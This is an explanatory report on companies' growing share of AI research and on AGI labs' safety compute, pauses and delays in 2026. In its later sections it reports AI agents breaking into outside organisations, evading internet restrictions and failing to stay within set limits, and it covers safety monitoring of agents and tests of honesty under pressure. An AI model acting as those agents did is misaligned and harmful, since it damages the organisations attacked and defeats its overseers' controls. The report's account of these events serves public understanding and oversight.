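Universities once did most of the basic research in AI, and companies concentrated on applying it. In a 2023 *Science* paper summarised by MIT Sloan, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far companies had also moved into basic research. The table shows their main results. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models.

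| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| Share of the ten largest models that came from industry | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| How often industry, alone or with universities, led 20 benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% since 2020 |

Newer figures are consistent with this. Miserocchi and colleagues put industry's share of AI conference papers at over 45%, and Stanford's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024.

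Companies' lead over universities is clearest in the largest models because these are expensive to build. In 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. A student with a few chips can still invent a better training method but may be unable to show that it works at the scale companies care about.

Companies look less dominant when papers are counted by who funded them. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, read the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. Companies funded 11% of papers in 2020 and 9% in 2022, while public and nonprofit funders supported about half over a similar period. But acknowledgements can miss research that a company does with its own staff and budget, and the data end in 2022.

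Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The company-funded papers were also more likely to cite recent work, and slightly more likely to cite one another. This pattern could help a few companies set the research agenda, or it could just mean that they fund popular, fast-moving subjects.

### The hardware lottery

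Ideas also succeed or fail because of the chips available to test them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Suppose one method needs 10 units of calculation to reach a given result but can use only 5% of a chip's capacity. Another needs 40 units but can use 50%. The first takes as much chip time as 200 units at full capacity (10 / 0.05), and the second takes as much as 80 (40 / 0.5). A laboratory would choose the second method even though it needs four times as much calculation.

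Neural networks won this lottery. Their main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. By then, companies had developed powerful graphics chips for video games, which happened to suit the calculations in a neural network. Geoffrey Hinton later proposed capsule networks as a better way to recognise how the parts of an object fit together, but Google engineers reported in 2019 that these networks ran poorly on the same kind of chip.

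Researchers also design methods to fit the chips they have, so luck is only part of the explanation. Google's researchers made the transformer easy to train on many processors at once, which helped it replace earlier language models.

Private money makes it harder to displace the dominant methods in AI research. Chip makers adapt their products to the methods their largest customers use, and Hooker argues that this specialisation makes it increasingly expensive to try anything else. Technology giants now spend much of their capital budgets on chips that suit today's models, so an idea that needed different chips would have to be good enough to justify replacing them.

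Hooker's examples show that hardware has delayed good ideas in the past, but they can't establish how many better ideas researchers are missing now, because nobody has tested those ideas properly.

### Do researchers become less original in companies?

Researchers who move from universities to companies publish fewer papers, and *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues) suggests that their papers are also less original. Its data cover 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies.

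Jurowetzki and colleagues found that the longer researchers stayed in industry, the less disruptive, less novel and less cited their work became. Researchers call a paper disruptive if later work cites it in place of the papers it built on. A common index takes the number of later papers that cite only the new work, subtracts the number that cite both it and its sources, and divides by the number that cite either. If 60 papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its sources, the score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4.

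Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared university and company teams over 25 years in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. University teams produced more novel papers, but company teams were more likely to write highly cited and disruptive papers, and several times more likely to build the best model of its kind. The two studies can both be right about disruption, because Liang and colleagues compared different teams while Jurowetzki and colleagues followed people who changed jobs. A company could publish more disruptive work than a university even if its recruits had done more disruptive work before they joined.

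Citations are also a poor measure of the quality of all of a company's research, because companies can choose what to publish. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which studied an earlier sample of about 60,700 researchers, found that those in industry wrote fewer papers but received about twice as many citations per paper. It suggests that companies may publish only their most important results. But a company could also keep its most original work secret and publish the rest, which would make its researchers look less inventive than they are.

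Miserocchi and colleagues report that people who joined one of six large technology companies wrote more of the most cited papers in AI but fewer of the most cited papers in other areas of computer science. They also became 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited.

This evidence doesn't prove that AI as a whole has become less original. Wu and colleagues cite one study that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, when companies were hiring heavily, and another that found AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

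### What companies have stopped publishing

OpenAI described its early GPT models in detail, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, training method and the amount of compute used. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing. Current and former researchers said that papers now needed more internal approval, and that those on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now. Researchers also said that it had become harder to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, and that DeepMind had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.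 The company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

A company has a financial reason to keep a useful method secret. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. A method that cut this by 5% would have saved it about $940 million. If Anthropic published the method, a rival with similar costs could save as much without paying for the research, and Anthropic would lose its cost advantage.

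Companies used to have good reasons to publish their research. Klinger and colleagues note that publishing helped companies attract researchers, and that outsiders' improvements were most valuable to companies with large amounts of data and computing power. They also note that the technology giants mostly worked in neighbouring markets instead of competing directly. In 2017 Google could publish the transformer without expecting to lose many search customers. Now OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar models to the same businesses, so they have more to lose by sharing their research.

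Companies may also hold back research that would embarrass them, even if it contains nothing a rival could use. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethics team, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google objected to it. Gebru said Google dismissed her during the dispute, while Google said she had resigned. The company dismissed her colleague Margaret Mitchell a few months later.

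OpenAI's economists have had a similar dispute. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham had left the company's economic research team after telling colleagues that the team was struggling to combine rigorous analysis with what he saw as advocacy for OpenAI. WIRED's sources said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work and had widened its range of subjects. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to such problems as well as publish research about them.

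Outsiders have not seen the unpublished findings, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI rejected weak research or unwelcome conclusions. An independent editor with the power to publish would help settle this, but companies have little reason to appoint one.

Companies still release software that other researchers use, some models that anyone can download, and safety tests for many of their new models. In 2025 DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind its R1 model, first online and later in *Nature*. This shows that competition does not force every company to keep its methods secret, though DeepSeek had no outside investors to object.

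Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and the companies covered may explain part of the fall. Companies remained especially secretive about training data and compute.

### Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

If companies fund much of the field and many of them say they want AGI, researchers may adopt that aim without deciding that it is the best one. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not make AGI their guiding goal. Mitchell, whom Google dismissed, is one of the paper's 16 authors.

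"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes six traps in setting research goals. People who use the same word for different aims can wrongly think they agree, and a vague aim makes claims of progress hard to test. Researchers may treat the choice of aim as purely technical, although it depends on values. They may adopt an aim because of funding or circumstances rather than merit, which the paper calls a "goal lottery". They may also use the promise of generality to put off deciding what a system is for, and overlook communities and disciplines outside the field.

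Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more kinds of people. A team trying to detect a certain cancer earlier, for instance, would know whether it had succeeded.

Defenders of a common aim can point to how much shared targets have helped AI. Hinton's 2012 system for recognising objects in pictures won a public contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. Every team used the same pictures and scoring, so other researchers quickly saw that neural networks were worth trying. The statistician David Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open contests explain much of the field's rapid progress.

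But this history mostly supports working on specific, measurable tasks, which is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. AGI has no agreed test, and a high benchmark score shows only that a model is good at that benchmark.

Aiming for generality led some researchers to ideas they might have missed with narrower goals. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a broad range of text and found that it could attempt many tasks from a few examples, when most researchers were still adapting a separate model to each task. AGI can therefore be a productive aim for some laboratories even if it isn't a sensible one for the whole field. The disagreement over whether the field should pursue AGI matters most to public funders. Private laboratories can choose their own aims, but if a government adopts the same aim, fewer people are left to work on anything else.

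### Do neolabs restore variety?

Several neolab founders say they want to study methods that the large companies neglect, such as reinforcement learning, world models and learning from less data. If their labs try ideas that would otherwise go untested, they make the field more varied.

Neolabs' subjects are less neglected than their pitches suggest. Reinforcement learning was the most common topic at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied until language models overtook it in 2024, and the large companies use it to train their own models. Khanbayov and Kurban also list world models among the topics that might surge by 2028. Their method is a weak guide. In an earlier test, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge, though this was twice the rate for topics in general. Neolabs may differ from the large companies more in how much they rely on these methods than in the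 methods themselves.

Neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised only about 4% as much as the leading laboratories, by Radical Ventures' count. Most neolabs buy or rent the same kinds of chips as everyone else, so the hardware lottery still affects their choice of methods.

Secrecy reduces the value of whatever variety secretive laboratories add to the field. Klinger and colleagues argue that variety gives a field something to fall back on if the dominant method disappoints, and lets researchers combine ideas from different traditions. A secretive laboratory can still provide the fallback by eventually selling a product, but outsiders cannot combine its ideas with their own and may waste years repeating experiments that have already failed there.

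Neolabs differ in how much they share. Safe Superintelligence has published no research, while AMI Labs has said it intends to publish papers and release much of its code. Investors may tolerate this openness while a lab is trying to attract researchers but object once it has a method worth copying.

### Public compute and open laboratories

Public compute lets university researchers run larger experiments without joining a company. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to computing donated by companies. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. It cost about £225 million, roughly what Google spends on capital projects in half a day.

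Demand for national research computers usually far exceeds supply. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national research computers grew 25-fold from 2013, while the system could meet only about 20% of it. They also found that American civilian agencies spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

Even with time on a supercomputer, researchers cannot see how a company trained its model. Open laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, make this possible for their own models. Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so other researchers can check whether a model saw a test question during training, or change the data and see how the model changes. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a similarly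 open model, Apertus, in September 2025.

Neither Olmo nor Apertus matches the best commercial models, and Ai2 has far less money than its commercial rivals. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 and its university partners $152 million over five years. Reflection AI pays SpaceX about the same amount every month for chips. Nvidia provided just over half of the $152 million, and it gains when more researchers build models on its chips.

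Even a much larger public budget might not make research more varied. Klinger and colleagues point out that governments, like companies, want quick economic results, and that officials cannot easily tell which unfashionable ideas deserve support. Isambard-AI and the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus both use Nvidia chips, so they help academics more with mainstream methods than with alternatives. A funder that wanted more variety could reserve some money for methods that run badly on those chips, and accept that most of these methods will fail.

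## How much do AGI companies spend on safety, and what happens when safety costs them revenue?

Anthropic seems to be the only leading AGI company to have published the share of its research compute used for safety, and its figure covers a single week. There is more evidence of how companies behave when safety concerns delay their work. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all paused training or held back a model, mostly after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. None of these delays has visibly hurt a company's revenue, though the latest is too recent to judge.

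### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, five days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company proposed that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes this as work such as alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and evaluation. The safety share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

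The true effort may be larger. Soni reports that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research also depends more on people's expertise than on chips. But Anthropic chose the week and sorted the work itself. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

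Safety work takes a small share of Anthropic's compute, but that share may have been worth about $430 million in the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost the company about $9.8 billion that quarter, and in the first half of the year at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving customers. The $430 million figure is a rough estimate that assumes research took 73% of the third-quarter bill and the July week was typical. It excludes salaries.

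Press accounts of Anthropic's S-1 mention no figure for safety spending. The filing disclosed how much the company had promised to pay Google for computing, but apparently not how much it spent on preventing the catastrophes it warned about. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing.

Without budget figures, outsiders have tried counting publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke counted the safety posts among companies' published research, but concedes that preprints would be a better source than blog posts. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which the count probably missed. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of all AI papers between 2017 and 2022 were about safety.

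### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

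OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many people thought it had promised a fifth of all its compute. It referred to the same fixed amount when US senators asked whether it would honour the promise. The difference matters because OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The promise may have covered more than that, because "secured" compute could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

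OpenAI has since given another 20% figure, this time for monitoring its agents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it introduced new safety monitoring that adds about 20% to compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If this applied to a whole data centre, chips that could previously do 120 tasks would now do 100. The figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which is for research, because monitoring uses compute whenever agents run.

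OpenAI is also in dispute with some of its safety staff. In October 2026 three researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that it was worrying to let the labs police themselves when the time between models was "measured in weeks". These accounts give only one side of the dispute, but a compute budget would be a poor measure of safety at a company where researchers were afraid to report what they found.

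### Funding and careers outside the companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research in one call for proposals. By the estimate above, Anthropic's safety work uses $40 million worth of compute in about nine days. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has a budget of about £66 million a year. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and helping society withstand the effects of AI, but didn't say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

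Outside funders can support work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as research that makes their models look bad. But several of these funders also depend on the industry's success. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic. The Anthropic founders' charitable pledges could eventually far exceed all existing safety grants.

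Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, has said that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders would have found the money without him, so his investment did little to speed up AI. This is plausible for Anthropic's later rounds, when investors competed to buy shares. It is less certain for the first round, because early support from people known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic attract staff and other investors.

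Researchers enter the field through PhDs, ordinary engineering jobs and short fellowships. MATS, a Berkeley-based training programme supported by Coefficient Giving, pays newcomers to spend several months on a research project with an experienced mentor, who may work at an AGI company. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and has hired some of its fellows. The careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends that some engineers apply to Anthropic, although critics in the safety community have asked the charity to stop.

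AGI companies offer many of the best-paid jobs in safety research and most of the compute for it. A charity may pay to train a researcher whom an AGI company then hires. The researcher may do more useful work there, with access to unreleased models, but will need the company's permission to publish and may hold shares that would lose value if the company delayed its models for a long time.

### When does safety pay for itself?

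Some safety research makes products better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted to teach systems aims that nobody could write down exactly. OpenAI later used this method to make its language models follow instructions, work that also led to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

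Customers will also pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files or leak their data. And when a company stops thieves from copying its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it protects its most valuable property as well as the public.

Companies have less financial incentive to take precautions that mainly help other people. If a fault in a model would drive away customers worth $500 million, and fixing it would cost $200 million, the company would fix it. But suppose the fault instead helps criminals break into hospitals' computers. The hospitals might lose $5 billion, while the company expects to lose only $100 million in fines and sales. The $200 million repair would then cost the company twice as much as it saved.

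When disasters are rare, a careless company usually looks like a well-run one. A manager who drops a precaution against an accident with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 95% chance of getting through five years without it. During that time, the company will have lower costs than a more careful rival, and its sales figures won't reflect the added risk.

Testing before a launch is also easy to cut, because managers see its cost immediately but may never learn which problems an extra month of testing prevented.

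### Safetywashing

A company can also claim progress on safety without doing any safety research. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of language models a single score for general capability, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking on capability.

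For many safety tests, ranking models by their safety scores gave a very similar order to ranking them by capability. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A company that trained a larger model could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score and present it as an advance in safety. On some other tests, such as one measuring knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models did worse.

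A property can be important even when the correlation is high. People are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. But if ordinary training produces the improvement anyway, safety funders don't need to pay for it, and they can't use the score to judge whether anything else has become safer.

Ren and colleagues recommended tests on which more capable models do not automatically score better. In 2025 Ren and others released one such test, MASK, which measures honesty separately from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model treats as true, then pressures the model to say something else. More capable models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty.

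The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies more broadly, using a panel of experts to grade their policies and practices. In July 2025 Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep AGI under control. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the panel's grades depend on judgement, but a company can't raise its grade just by training a larger model.

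Safetywashing could also distort figures for compute, if companies relabelled product work as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Each company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want the figures to end up in financial disclosures, where a false number could bring lawsuits. They think determined cheaters could get past basic audits, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety, although the two percentages may be of different totals.

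AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler test. Companies would have to publish, with few exceptions, the code and results of all research they counted towards a minimum share for safety. They would then have little reason to hide capability research in the safety budget, because rivals could copy it.

### Where would more safety compute come from?

A company that wants to give more chips to safety research can take them from customers, which reduces sales immediately, or from capability research, which delays the next model and so reduces later sales.

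Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model of a period of very rapid AI progress to compare taking chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking them from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but it also exposes the public to the risks at each stage for longer and delays the benefits. In the model, it is better to take chips from customers alone if customers would gain a great deal from reaching the end of this period, and from both sources if they would gain less.

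Under Gan's main assumptions, shifting chips from customers to safety work early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by at most one more percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute improves safety, so these numbers are mainly useful for comparing policies within the model.

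A regulator might like this solution better than a company would, since current customers provide the revenue. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a slowdown that would suit companies better in the short run. Capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers' share rises from about a fifth to 51%. Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it has, so this kind of change could increase its sales at first. It would lose customers later if rivals didn't slow down and released better models.

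### The delays and reversals of 2026

The table shows the main cases in 2026 in which safety conflicted with revenue. Its sources are KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and press reports from the time of each decision.

| Decision | What came before | Known commercial cost | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
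| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (February) | Growing competition | None, since it avoided a possible future cost | The new policy is public |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside hacking tests (August) | Its models had broken into three organisations | Not published | None known |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | About 20% more compute for monitoring | Outsiders examined the attack, not the pause |
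| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Not published | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | Not published | None known |
| Meta delays a Muse model (disclosed in September) | Another company's systems had been open to Muse in a test | Not published | None known |
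| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks (November) | No new incident, according to Amodei | "Costly", with no figure | None known |

In February, Anthropic dropped its clearest promise to put safety before revenue. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors went ahead. This may be true, but competitors were just as likely to go ahead when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic had since become a $380 billion company, so keeping the promise could have cost it far more than before.

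OpenAI's pauses came after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had become public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. A month later, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point. At the end of August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant only that it didn't need to stop all training.

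OpenAI had a stronger commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to start selling the model in October. Its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU, and in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Customers might also have objected to such an agent. OpenAI therefore gave up early sales of a product that could have damaged its reputation, and could still sell the previous model while it worked on the next.

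KTVU reports that Meta's Muse hacked another company during a security test, after a setup mistake gave it access to the internet. The following month, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. Meta has not published how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

### Anthropic's delay after its listing

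On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones.

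Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports. That is about 2% of its workforce, but it includes some senior technical leaders. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the problems were. Amodei said it was typical of what AI now finds across the industry.

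This six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a company will slow down even if its competitors don't. thezvi had read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay is also substantial if, as Amodei said, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The delay's cost is unclear. If it postponed all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, and the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month as it did in October, the company would lose about $14 billion of revenue over a year. That estimate is probably much too high, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and use the idle chips for customers or other research. Any loss would come months later, when the new model would have gone on sale. Investors' reaction is also unclear. Scripps News put Anthropic's value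 at around $1.3 trillion when the company announced the delay, but its shares had already fallen to that level the week before.

Some of the work should also benefit Anthropic's business, since better security protects its trade secrets and a more reliable model is easier to sell. The delay is consistent with the weaker policy Anthropic adopted in February, because thezvi thought in late October that the company had regained the lead. A delay while it was behind would be a harder test of its commitment to safety.

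### Would companies have acted before an incident?

Amodei said that no safety or security incident at Anthropic had prompted the November delay. But the delay followed a summer of incidents, including three break-ins by Anthropic's own models, and employees, politicians and the public had been calling for more caution. We can't tell whether the company would have delayed the model without those incidents and that pressure.

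AI companies have sometimes delayed or limited releases before an incident. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the early market, so waiting may have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In 2022, however, the companies had much less revenue at stake and no contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

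Companies seem to face more pressure over incidents once outsiders know about them. In September 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. KTVU reported that the disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Without the inquiry, customers and regulators might not have heard about the hacks, and Google would have had less reason to change anything. Rules that require companies to report incidents quickly could therefore improve safety more than a larger research budget would.

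Outside reviewers can also find warning signs before anything goes wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a rare case in which outsiders saw enough private information to check a company's conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

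A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't when crossing it would require expensive precautions. METR could publish its disagreement, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any non-public information, as Anthropic was allowed to do. But METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. If models arrive every few weeks, a review that takes months comes too late to change the decision it examines, though it can improve the next one.

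### Does building frontier models make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that it has to build advanced models to learn how to make them safe. A small model can't plan well enough to deceive its testers, for instance, so researchers need a large one to study deception. Selling the model pays for the work, and Anthropic's safety research probably uses more compute than all charitable funders could buy.

Amodei also thinks a successful and careful company can change its competitors, an effect he calls a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead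 for its mission.

Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, likes the recruiting method but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages other companies to be more careful but also to build superintelligence sooner. He doesn't think Anthropic has to lead the race to build superintelligence in order to encourage caution, because a company in second place could still set a good example.

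In Anthropic's early years, Amodei said the company should build models close to the best available so that it could study them, but should not race ahead. It now tells investors that it needs frequent releases to compete. Critics think this change was predictable, because a company that needs investors and cloud suppliers to pay for its chips must keep growing to satisfy them. Outside researchers could study the most capable models without building them if companies gave them enough access, as Anthropic did for METR, but somebody would still have to build them.

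Safety research can also speed up AI development. The method that taught models to follow instructions made them easier to control, but it also gave OpenAI a product that brought in billions of dollars for larger models. Supporters of Anthropic reply that other companies would have found such a method anyway, and that having capable models nobody could steer would be worse.

The funding argument depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. At Anthropic's July proportions, an extra $100 of research compute buys $6 of safety research and $94 of work that at least partly advances capability. If the $100 would otherwise have gone to a laboratory that spent $2 on safety, investing in Anthropic adds $4 of safety research without speeding up AI progress overall. If nobody would otherwise have spent it on AI, the investment also adds the $94 of other work, which speeds up progress. Investors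 already had many other AI companies to invest in by 2026, which favours Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic's success has also drawn new money into the industry.

People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about Anthropic because they expect different dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks very good to someone who thinks careful, competent work can solve the remaining problems. He credits it with taking bold stands at substantial cost, but suspects that the problems go well beyond what its methods can handle. If he is right, a company could spend far more than 6% on safety, delay every model by six weeks and still build something it cannot control.
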